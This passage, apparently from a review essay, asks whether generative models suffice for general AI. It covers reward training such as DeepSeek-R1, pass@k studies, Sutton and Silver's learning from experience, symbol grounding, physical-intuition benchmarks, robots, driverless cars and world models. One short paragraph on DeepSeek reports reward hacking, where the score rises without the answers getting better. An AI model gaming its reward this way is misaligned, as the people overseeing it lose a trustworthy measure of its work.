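| 0 | 0 |

The formula only reweights answers that the base model can already give, so an answer with probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward. This is the simplest argument that reward training needs a generative model.

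Taken literally, the argument proves little, because a network almost never gives any answer a probability of exactly zero, and many developers use a much weaker penalty. With $\beta=0.001$, the multiplier is about $10^{434}$, so in theory even an answer with a probability of one in $10^{400}$ becomes nearly certain.

In practice, training can only reward answers that the model generates. Suppose an untrained network gives equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens. It would generate one particular 100-token solution about once in $10^{470}$ attempts. Even if $10^{100}$ wordings were acceptable, it would need about $10^{370}$ attempts to find one. A base model trained on many solutions to similar problems may need only a few attempts.

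### DeepSeek-R1

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek tested how much rewards could improve a base model's reasoning without any examples of good reasoning. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The model wrote 16 answers to each question in mathematics, programming or logic. A program then rewarded it for correct results and for putting its reasoning and final answer in separate, marked parts.

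The training method, called GRPO, compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the other rewards in its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

The result $A_i$ is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are right and the reward depends only on correctness, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

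On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. A majority vote among its answers reached 86.7%. Training took 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. As it went on, the model wrote longer reasoning and increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Training did not reward these habits directly, so they spread because they led to more correct answers.

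The output of this first model, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, the team started again from the base model, trained it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, and then did more reward training. Next, the team selected good outputs, mixed them with other material and trained on about 800,000 examples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey of such methods. A last round of reward training added scores for helpfulness and safety.

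| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad (CNMO 2024) | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Competitive programming (Codeforces rating) | 1444 | 2029 |
| Following instructions exactly (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 83.3% |

Rewarding correct answers had already produced nearly all the model's skill in mathematics and science. The later stages mainly improved its programming and made it easier to use, but they lowered its scores on two of the tests.

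The experiment is strong evidence for the narrow reading, that the base model alone is not enough, but it also shows how much the base model contributed. Guo and colleagues explain that its training text included a lot of mathematics and code, so it could already generate plausible solutions for reward training to select from. Some web pages in that text also contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero may therefore have picked up some of its reasoning habits indirectly from other AI systems, and reward training may have strengthened those habits rather than created them.

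The method also depends on a reliable reward. For tasks such as writing, DeepSeek had to use a learned model of human preferences, and Guo and colleagues found that too much training against it could lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises without the answers getting better. They used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps.

### New abilities or better odds

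A rise from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that the model can now solve problems it couldn't solve before, or that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish these possibilities using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring which problems the model can solve at all.

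The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a test has only two problems, and training makes the model much better at the first but removes its small chance of solving the second:

| | Chance on problem 1 | Chance on problem 2 | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. Reward-trained models did better with only a few attempts at each problem, but the base models they started from overtook them after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

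Guessing by the base models can't explain most of the effect. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get about 23% of the problems right at least once in 256 attempts. The researchers therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 elementary problems and for 5 of 6 AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case. The programming results showed the same pattern, and a guess will almost never pass a full set of software tests.

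Reward training also makes a model's output less varied, but this explains only part of the loss. When the researchers matched the trained model's randomness to the base model's, the trained model still solved fewer problems over many attempts. Adding a penalty for moving away from the base model made pass@128 much worse. Only distillation, which trains a model to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one, clearly beat the base model at every number of attempts.

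*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to how GRPO compares answers. If all the answers in a group are wrong, each reward equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. With groups of 16, this happens 85% of the time if each answer has a 1% chance of being correct, and 99.8% of the time if the chance is one in 10,000. The model therefore gets almost no reward to learn from on the questions that could extend its range.

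Cai and colleagues tested a remedy on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They found problems at the edge of each model's ability, trained it on a teacher's solutions to a few of them, and then ran ordinary reward training. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the starting models, whereas ordinary reward training alone lowered it by 0.5 points. So reward training can build on a new kind of solution once the model has some chance of producing it, but in this study the first examples came from a teacher.

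There is also evidence that rewards can extend a model's range without a teacher. Cai and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reward training did so, and other studies in which researchers found improvements when they judged the reasoning as well as the final answer. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model given much more training would eventually overtake its base model. Their experiments used short training runs and small models that are now more than a year old, so they don't show that the leading models of 2026 have the same limit.

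For long tasks, the distinction between gaining new abilities and improving the odds of success partly disappears. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the whole task about once in $10^{30}$ attempts. If reward training raises its accuracy on each step to 99%, it will succeed 37% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but nobody could have run enough attempts to get the finished task from it. This is probably the best way to reconcile the pass@k results with the mathematics of 2026, which came from models that could keep working correctly for a very long time.

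In September 2026, three researchers who train models discussed the effects of reward training in Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. According to 张's Chinese summary of the discussion, *我们距离RSI还有多远*, Charlie O'Neill of Baseten described tasks on which a model's success rate jumps from 0.5% to 90% during training. O'Neill also said that reward training changes a model's parameters very little, which limits how much new knowledge it can add. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that it makes creative writing more repetitive, with recurring themes and character names. These are practitioners' impressions, but they fit the measured pattern of large gains in reliability and a loss of variety.

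### The era of experience

In most of these experiments, a short stage of reward training follows a very long stage of training on prediction. Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, think experience should become the main source of learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI developers have used up most of the human data that could improve a strong system, or soon will. They add that imitation can't supply a theorem or a technology that nobody has thought of yet. An agent that acts and observes the results creates new data, which become more useful as the agent improves.

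AlphaProof is an example of learning from experience. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more by trying out proof steps in the proof checker Lean.

Silver and Sutton want four changes, which a health assistant can illustrate. A typical chatbot carries little or nothing from one conversation to the next, but their agent would follow the user for months or years and adapt. It would take in data from wearable devices and act through software, instead of only exchanging text with people. Its rewards would come from measured results, such as sleep duration and resting heart rate, rather than from an expert's opinion of its advice. It would also plan by predicting how the user will respond to its actions, and it could learn ways of thinking that don't imitate human reasoning.

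The change in rewards matters most to the argument. An expert who rates cake recipes by reading them will reject an odd one that would have tasted good, so an agent trained on such ratings can't get far beyond what experts already believe. If people bake the cake and report how it tastes, the agent can discover that the experts were wrong. Silver and Sutton make the same point about science. A system that had learned only from the thinking of 1,000 years ago might explain physical events in religious terms. It would have to run experiments to correct this, because imitating that thinking better would not help.

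But measured results can also mislead. For example, a drug can lower a person's resting heart rate without making them fitter. Silver and Sutton propose using a network to combine many signals according to the user's goal, then adjusting the combination based on the user's satisfaction. This would catch errors the user notices, but it would work less well when the harm appears years later or when the agent has learned to please the user.

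Silver and Sutton's forecast about human data has held up only in part. They wrote in April 2025 that progress from human data alone was slowing, but OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since February 2026. Machine-written training data may account for some of that. Their prediction that learning from a reliable checker would take AI beyond existing human knowledge looks much stronger after the new proofs of 2026. The models that produced those proofs had first learned to predict human text, which is consistent with Silver and Sutton's aim of combining AlphaZero's ability to discover strategies for itself with the generality that language models get from human data.

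Both authors have since moved towards dropping that first stage. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026) reports a talk on July 19, 2026, in which Sutton said that a general AI should learn as a baby does, only from its actions, observations and rewards. His design, OaK (Options and Knowledge), is an agent that sets its own subproblems. It learns a skill, or "option", for solving each one, and learns where each skill leads, so that it can plan in large steps. Sutton said that nobody can build OaK yet and that general AI might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years.

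The same month, Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). A human brain uses roughly the same amount of power. In a later podcast about the new company, Oak Lab, he estimated that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence (Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*).

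The number is an opinion, since there is no agreed unit for measuring intelligence. Still, it is less dismissive than "dead end", because it implies that language models have captured a real part of the problem. That doesn't mean Sutton considers them necessary. A different kind of system could acquire the same quarter of intelligence by learning from experience, and his own design starts without a language model.

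Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, takes the same position. Its investor Sequoia Capital describes the plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "No pre-training. No imitation." Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company was worth $5 billion in September 2026. The valuation shows that investors take the idea seriously, but it isn't evidence that the idea works.

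### Why start from a generative model

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton in 2025, suggested that learning from experience might instead build on language models (Dwarkesh Podcast). The main reason is that a beginner earns rewards too rarely to learn from them. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this problem is especially severe when the subject or style of reasoning is new to the model.

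Rewards also carry little information. A right-or-wrong verdict supplies at most one bit per attempt, and it supplies that much only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, the average is about 0.08 bits, and at one in a million it is about 0.00002 bits. By contrast, training on a 1,000-token text at a loss of one bit per token supplies about 1,000 bits, whether or not the model could have solved the problem itself.

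But most of those bits have little to do with solving the problem. In the 2026 discussion, Beren Millidge of the company Zyphra argued that imitation makes a model match every token of an example, including many that don't matter, while the single bit from a reward concerns something that does matter. He also credited a stage between pretraining and reward training, in which developers train the model on large amounts of machine-written reasoning. According to 张's summary, he estimated that this stage takes the model about 80% of the way to the finished version. If that is right, reward training works so well partly because it starts with a model that imitation has already brought most of the way.

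AlphaZero is the best evidence for starting without human data, since it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. But board games give a beginner plenty of feedback, because every game ends and a player that moves at random will win fairly often against an equally bad opponent. The opponent also stays at the right level of difficulty as both sides improve. A beginner that writes random tokens will almost never produce a working program or a valid legal argument, and it has no equally weak opponent to learn against.

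Designers could supply those steps by building a long series of tasks, each slightly harder than the last. Sequoia Capital describes Ineffable's learner as acting "in a world built to teach it". This could work, but people would have to put a lot of their knowledge into that world. AlphaProof needed human proofs to get started, even though Lean could check every step it tried.

Babies inherit brains that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. That inheritance may do part of the job of pretraining, so babies may not show that a general intelligence can do without it. They also learn much of what they know from other people. Silver and Sutton accept that human data and experience can overlap, since a person can be part of an agent's surroundings. An agent that began with only actions and rewards would still have to learn what people have written about law, history and medicine,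 because it could not rediscover most of that by trial and error. It could read those texts after learning to act, but predicting them might still be the most efficient way to learn what they contain.

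## Grounding in perception and the physical world

Some critics think a language model's symbols lack grounding, which is what philosophers call the connection between symbols and the things they stand for. A language model starts with the word "cup", whereas an agent that learned by acting, as Sutton and Silver propose, would have handled many cups before it first read the word. If general AI needs grounding and text can't supply it, developers will have to add perception, action or both.

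### The octopus argument

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more Chinese characters, so the learner could look up words forever without finding out what any of them means. Harnad proposed connecting some basic symbols directly to the senses and building the others from those. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes", and then identify the first zebra they see.

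The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker wants to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. Their thought experiment goes like this:

1. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange text messages through an underwater cable.
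2. An octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable. It is very good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A.
3. The octopus cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Most of the messages are small talk, so A doesn't notice.
4. A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions and asks how B got on with building one. The octopus can't build or picture a catapult, but it gets by with vague praise.
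5. A bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to fight it off. The octopus has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything, so it has no useful answer.

Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning.

The argument contains a prediction about behaviour and a claim about meaning. The prediction has not held up for language models, since current chatbots give usable advice about bears and can find faults in the design of a catapult. The octopus had seen only two people's messages, while a language model is trained on many accounts of bear attacks and a lot of engineering text. Most people's knowledge of bear attacks is second-hand, so the objection that the model merely passes on what people with real experience wrote would apply to them too.

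Bender and Koller define meaning independently of behaviour, so even a perfect answer about the bear would mean nothing to the octopus. But general AI is usually defined by what a system can do, so their argument counts against generative models only if this lack of grounding causes failures that we can observe.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is that people write about real things, so a network that predicts their writing can learn some of the structure of those things, much as Othello-GPT recovered a board from a list of moves. In The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025), Benjamin Spiegel objects that Othello is a special case. Its moves fully determine the board, and two people can play a whole game with pen and paper, which is not true of physical tasks such as sweeping a floor.

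Spiegel also thinks that models can avoid nonsense such as "The fridge is in the apple" without knowing about size. They could learn a specific rule of grammar that allows "the apple" before "is in the fridge" but not the reverse. This would work for a few objects, but 10,000 objects form almost 100 million ordered pairs, and storing one rough size for each object takes far less space. The compression argument therefore suggests that a model would learn about sizes, though the taxi and orbit experiments showed that a network may learn something less coherent.

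Another reply is that words get their reference from their history. The philosopher Hilary Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he had learned it from a community in which some people could tell them apart. A language model's "elm" has a similar history, which runs from trees to botanists to texts to the model's parameters. But so does the "elm" of a parrot that repeats the word, so this history alone isn't enough for us to say that a speaker is talking about trees.

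In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that for a network's internal state to be about elms, it must carry information about elms, and training must have favoured it for doing so. Training on human feedback could meet the second condition if people reward true answers, since states that track the facts then help the model earn rewards. If this is right, a model trained only on text can be grounded, and a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding.

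The most direct reply is that leading models no longer learn only from text. A network trained on captioned photographs can link the word "zebra" to what a zebra looks like, so it isn't limited to defining words by other words, as in Harnad's dictionary example. Generative models aren't restricted to text by definition, so an argument against text-only training doesn't show that they are "not enough", even in the narrow sense.

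Spiegel doubts that adding images and actions solves the problem. Developers often train a separate part for each kind of data and then join the parts, and he expects this to split each concept among them. He would use one perception system for text, images and video, and one action system for writing, moving and handling objects.

Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, object to the order in which most AI systems for robots are trained. These systems start with language and attach the other senses to it, whereas animals and children first learn by acting, and human language builds on what they have learned. In the paper's example, a robot asked to "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile" has to know where the cup is, whether the cup is within reach, how to grip it and what would happen if it broke. This describes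 the robot's needs well, but the fact that brains learn these things before language doesn't show that a machine must.

### How much a child sees

LeCun makes the case for perception with a calculation. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026) reports the version he gave in a recent interview:

| | Text used to train a large model | What a child sees by age four |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 20 to 30 trillion tokens | 16,000 waking hours, or 57.6 million seconds |
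| Data rate | 3 bytes per token | 2 megabytes per second |
| Total | 60 to 90 terabytes | About 115 terabytes |

LeCun estimates that nearly all the text publicly available on the Internet comes to about 100 terabytes, and that a small child has already taken in about as much data through the eyes alone. He says the text would take a person thousands of years to read. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

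The arithmetic is right, but the totals are about equal, so they aren't evidence that language models are short of data. The conclusion depends on the further premise that the visual data contain something essential that text leaves out.

Raw bytes are also a poor measure of what there is to learn. A child's view usually changes very little from one moment to the next. If compression could shrink the text to a tenth of its size and the visual signal to a hundredth, the model would have 6 to 9 terabytes of data and the child about 1.2. These ratios are only illustrative, and the visual signal may compress less than this because the retina removes some of the repetition before the signal reaches the optic nerve. A defender of LeCun could also reply that repetition is useful, since a learner can only predict data that contain patterns. But that is a reason to compare the patterns in the data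 rather than the number of bytes.

People born blind are a better test. They receive none of the 115 terabytes, yet they grow up with normal general intelligence. Much of what they know about the visible world comes from language. In 1985, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind girl who understood "look" as exploring something with her hands, and distinguished it from just touching it. Nicholas Saunderson, who lost his sight as a baby, held Newton's former chair at Cambridge in the eighteenth century and lectured on optics. These cases show that general intelligence doesn't need a huge amount of visual data, though it may still need the senses in general, because blind people learn a great deal from touch, sound and movement.

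*Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tests whether plenty of visual data will produce an understanding of the physical world. Its model, AVJ-WM, was trained to predict what comes next in about 100,000 hours of video, most of it with sound. That is six times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, and more than 200 terabytes of uncompressed images at the model's resolution and four frames per second. Yet AVJ-WM scored 49% on IntPhys 2, a test of basic physical understanding on which guessing scores 50%.

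So the amount of data can't explain the difference between the child and the machine. The child chooses what to look at and can drop a cup to find out what happens. The child's brain also starts with some structure. Pezzulo and colleagues note that some activity patterns that animals use for navigation appear before the animals have any experience of navigating.

### Einstein's falling observer

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that the lack of physical experience limits what language models can discover. He distinguishes induction, which finds general rules in many examples, from deduction, which works out what follows from a rule, and abduction, which invents an explanation for something surprising. He argues that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but that their structure makes them incapable of the creative leap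 in abduction.

His case study is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. In 1907 Einstein realised that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. Similarly, a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects fall just as they do on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same, which became a founding principle of the theory.

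Very little data pointed to this idea. Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate, and its one known failure was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that learned only by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost nothing to correct. Zahavy thinks it would more likely have added the planet than changed its theory of space and time. He accepts that a current model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's physical assumptions, but argues that Einstein reached them by imagining a bodily experience.

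Zahavy proposes connecting language models to interactive world models such as Google DeepMind's Genie, which generates environments that respond to a user's actions. A system could then run its own thought experiments, for example by cutting the cable of a simulated lift.

The history is a good argument against treating all discovery as data compression, but it is weak evidence that language models can't make the leap, because it rests on one discovery and largely on Einstein's own account of how he thought. Zahavy also counts the ARC puzzles as a test of abduction without the physical part, and reasoning models have made real progress on those. The facts Einstein used were also available in print. Physicists had written that all bodies fall at the same rate, and anyone can put the feeling of falling into words.

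The proposed remedy also fits the example badly. Einstein's insight was about the feeling of weight, and a simulator that generates moving pictures doesn't supply that feeling. If a system can use a description or calculation of the forces instead of the feeling, it may not need the pictures either.

Zahavy limits the proposal to the physical sciences and says that mathematics would need a different kind of simulation, so the proofs of 2026 don't refute him. They do show that models can find new ideas in a field where he also thinks such leaps are necessary. A direct test would be to train a strong model only on pre-1907 text and see whether it arrives at Einstein's principle.

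### Impossible events on video

Psychologists test what babies know about objects by showing them possible and impossible events and measuring how long they look at each. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method for AI with 1,416 computer-generated videos. The videos test whether a system can distinguish possible events from impossible ones in which objects stop existing when hidden, change shape, move along discontinuous paths or pass through each other.

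Each scene has four versions, two possible and two impossible. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path. If a brick obstacle stands in the way, the ball should hit it and change direction, so a video in which it rolls straight on is impossible. Without the obstacle, rolling straight on is normal and a sudden change of direction is impossible. Because each movement appears in both a possible and an impossible video, a system can't identify the impossible ones from the ball's path alone. Objects are often out of sight for part of the video, so the system also has to keep track of them.

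Bordes and colleagues found most models of early 2025 close to guessing. The newer scores below come from the Center for AI Safety's AI Dashboard, as Villar-Corrales and colleagues report them:

| System | Accuracy on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% |
| V-JEPA 2, a video prediction model | 58% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 75% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 77% |
| People | 96% |

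GPT-6 Astra has closed a little over half of the gap between GPT-4o and people. The comparison is rough because the test conditions differ and the answers to most of the videos have been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on some of them.

Models that learn mainly by predicting video have not improved in the same way. Villar-Corrales and colleagues found that all those they tested scored near 50%, even on an easier version of the test in which the model compares two videos. Information about whether an event is physically possible may also be hard to find inside such models. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) reports that simple probes of V-JEPA 2's activations distinguished possible from impossible events about 58% of the time, but identified the appearance of a scene about 98% of the time. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*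 (2026), probes of video diffusion models and other video networks scored about 55% to 68%.

LeCun's argument suggests that video models should be ahead of systems built around language, not behind them. The leading language-based systems are probably much larger and also train on images and video, so their lead doesn't show that they learned physics from text. But their lead is evidence against the wide reading of "not enough", because the systems that have improved most are built around language models.

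High scores on such tests can misleadingly suggest that a model understands simple physics. Video models had scored up to 98% on the original IntPhys, but Villar-Corrales and colleagues found that its designers had made many of the impossible videos by joining two computer renderings, and that the faint visual noise changed at the join. A program that looked only for this change picked out the impossible video in 99.8% of pairs. After the researchers removed the clue, the largest V-JEPA 2.1 model's score fell from 92.4% to 64.6%. AVJ-WM scored highest on the repaired test, at 70.8%.

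The same researchers built a harder test, IntPhys-X, in which a system has to combine sight and sound. For example, it might hear three drum strikes and have to choose between a video with two strikes and one with three. Gemini 4 Argon averaged 65.3% on the simpler tasks, where people scored about 95%. It judged an object's material correctly 79.0% of the time in real recordings, but only 58.5% of the time in synthetic pairs that differed only in material. The researchers suspect that models remember how familiar objects sound instead of inferring the material from what they see and hear.

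In the hardest task, a clip first shows which sound goes with each movement of three cups. The system then hears a series of these sounds and has to work out where the hidden ball ends up. People got 84.4% right, and no model did better than guessing. Writing out the steps makes it easy to track the ball when the swaps are described in words, so the difficulty probably lies in matching the sounds to the movements.

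Part of the gap comes from the models' input. Some take in only 1.6 to 5 video frames per second. When people watched at 2 frames per second, their accuracy at judging whether sound and picture were in time fell from 95.0% to 72.1%. A higher frame rate would improve the model's perception without any new kind of reasoning.

### Counting coffee mugs

If models lack a firm grasp of the world, they should make mistakes that people find absurd. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) looks for such mistakes with 544 easy questions, in 136 groups of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

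The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. A stricter score requires a model to answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, so one mistake in 16 answers fails the group. On this score, the same five models averaged 85.8%.

GPT-6.2 Astra led with 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on the strict score, which requires all 16 answers to be right. If its errors were random and evenly spread, its strict score would be only about 70%. Its errors are therefore concentrated on a few questions that it repeatedly gets wrong.

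Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models tested. Most were miscounted objects or misjudged positions, directions and paths. An AI judge labelled the errors, and a second AI judge put the share at 72%. Since 58% of the questions include an image, visual errors are more common than expected from the question mix, but not overwhelmingly.

More written reasoning does little for these mistakes. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its strict score fell by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but by only 3.1 on vision. This makes sense if the model has misread the picture, because reasoning from a count of five mugs won't help if the picture shows six.

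Individual people correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions in the 136 groups, a lower score than the best models got on a single try over all 544 questions. Nobody tested whether a person could get 16 answers in a row right. If people's errors were random, someone with 90.8% accuracy would do so only about 21% of the time, though human errors probably cluster too. People and models differ more clearly in which questions they find hard. Among the broad categories, people did best on vision and worst on mathematical and rule-following questions, while models did the opposite.

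Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model had already failed it, so the scores don't show how often models misread ordinary pictures. But models are improving quickly. On the vision questions, the strict score rose from 73.9% for GPT-6 Astra to 90.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 30.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 62.4% for Claude Fable 5.2. Misreading pictures therefore looks more like a weakness that developers are still reducing than a fixed limit of generative models.

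### Robots

Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, argue that tests on a screen can't establish whether a system is a general AI. Someone who asks "can I eat this banana?" may need to know whether it is ripe, made of wax or someone else's. A written question leaves out most of these details or settles them in advance. Tan and Jaiswal expect that most discerning researchers won't accept a system as a general AI until it has successfully operated a robot for a long time in ordinary, uncontrolled surroundings.

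That may predict well what convinces people, but it doesn't show that general intelligence needs a body with such skills. People with severe paralysis can't do these tasks either, and nobody doubts their general intelligence. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues leaves out physical skills for AI as well. If a definition instead includes repairing cars and preparing food, robots are essential.

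Many current robot systems are generative models. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction, and outputs movements. Google DeepMind's RT-2, an early example from 2023, represented the movements of a robot arm as tokens, so a model that had learned from web text and images could produce them the same way it produces words. In unfamiliar situations it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for the earlier RT-1, which had no such web training. This is fairly good evidence that knowledge learned first from text and pictures carries over to physical action.

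Later systems generate smooth movements with methods related to diffusion. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots using its π0.5 model to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes outside its training data. Robots still can't do everything a person does around the house. Pezzulo and colleagues list continual learning, adapting to new tasks and dealing reliably with people as unsolved problems. They also point out that models usually spend much less of their training interacting than learning from data that people have selected.

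### Driverless cars

LeCun has often used driving to show how much AI lacks. He says a 17-year-old can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while companies with vast amounts of driving data still don't have a car that can drive itself everywhere. He makes a similar point about robots by noting that a ten-year-old can clear a dinner table without much training.

Driverless cars have nevertheless become good at ordinary driving. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers in comparable conditions, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo did the analysis itself, but the distance is large enough that luck can't explain the difference. The cars give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

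Waymo's safety record shows that a machine can be safe in the physical world without learning about it as a child does. It doesn't show that a generative model alone can drive, because Waymo's cars also rely on laser sensors, radar and detailed maps, and they operate only in areas the company has prepared.

It also does not refute LeCun's point about efficiency. A 17-year-old needs only 20 hours to learn to drive because they already know so much about objects, people and roads, and this knowledge is most useful when something unusual happens. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Most human drivers would have understood what the patrol cars were doing, even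 if they had never seen such a roadblock.

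## Predicting the consequences of actions, with and without generation

A system has a world model, in the strict sense, if it can predict the next state of its surroundings from the current state and a possible action. Most drivers, for example, can predict what would happen if they tried to get around a police roadblock, though they have never done it. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved that certain kinds of general agent must contain a world model. If that model also has to be generative, generative models are necessary for general AI. LeCun thinks a world model need not be generative, and that it works better if it doesn't try to produce the images that would come next.

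### Planning with a world model

A world model estimates $p(s'\mid s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to the next state $s'$. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes a world model from a policy, which takes the situation and the task and outputs an action directly.

Suppose a robot has to push a cup 30 cm across a table to a mark near the far edge. According to its world model, a gentle push moves the cup 10 cm with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise leaves it where it is. A hard push moves it 30 cm with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise knocks it off the table. The robot can compare plans before it touches the cup:

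| Plan | Predicted chance that the cup reaches the mark |
|---|---|
| One hard push | 70% |
| Up to three gentle pushes | 73% |
| Up to four gentle pushes | 95% |

A robot has too many possible movements to compare them all, so many systems use the cross-entropy method. The software draws some action sequences at random, runs each through the world model and keeps those that end closest to the goal. It then draws new sequences similar to the ones it kept, and repeats this a few times. The robot carries out only the first action of the best plan, observes the result and plans again, so a wrong prediction doesn't necessarily ruin the task.

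The model of the cup contains no goal, so if the task changes to knocking the cup off the table, the robot can use the same probabilities to choose a hard push. A policy that had learned only to reach the mark would need new training. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes this separation between how the world works and what to do in it as a step towards more general intelligence. An agent can also train a policy on experience simulated by the model, which is cheaper and safer than practising with real cups.

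### The proof that general agents need one

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent system could react to its surroundings without representing them internally. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that this can't work for agents that are competent at a wide range of goals. Their theorem has three main premises:

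1. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. The transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
2. The agent accepts goals with up to $n$ steps, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, and then returning to the charger. It also accepts goals that offer a choice between such sequences.
3. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

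It is then possible to calculate an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability $P$ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The gentle push works with probability 0.9. If an agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate and can handle goals with 101 steps, the error is at most 0.045. With 10,001 steps, the error is at most 0.0045.

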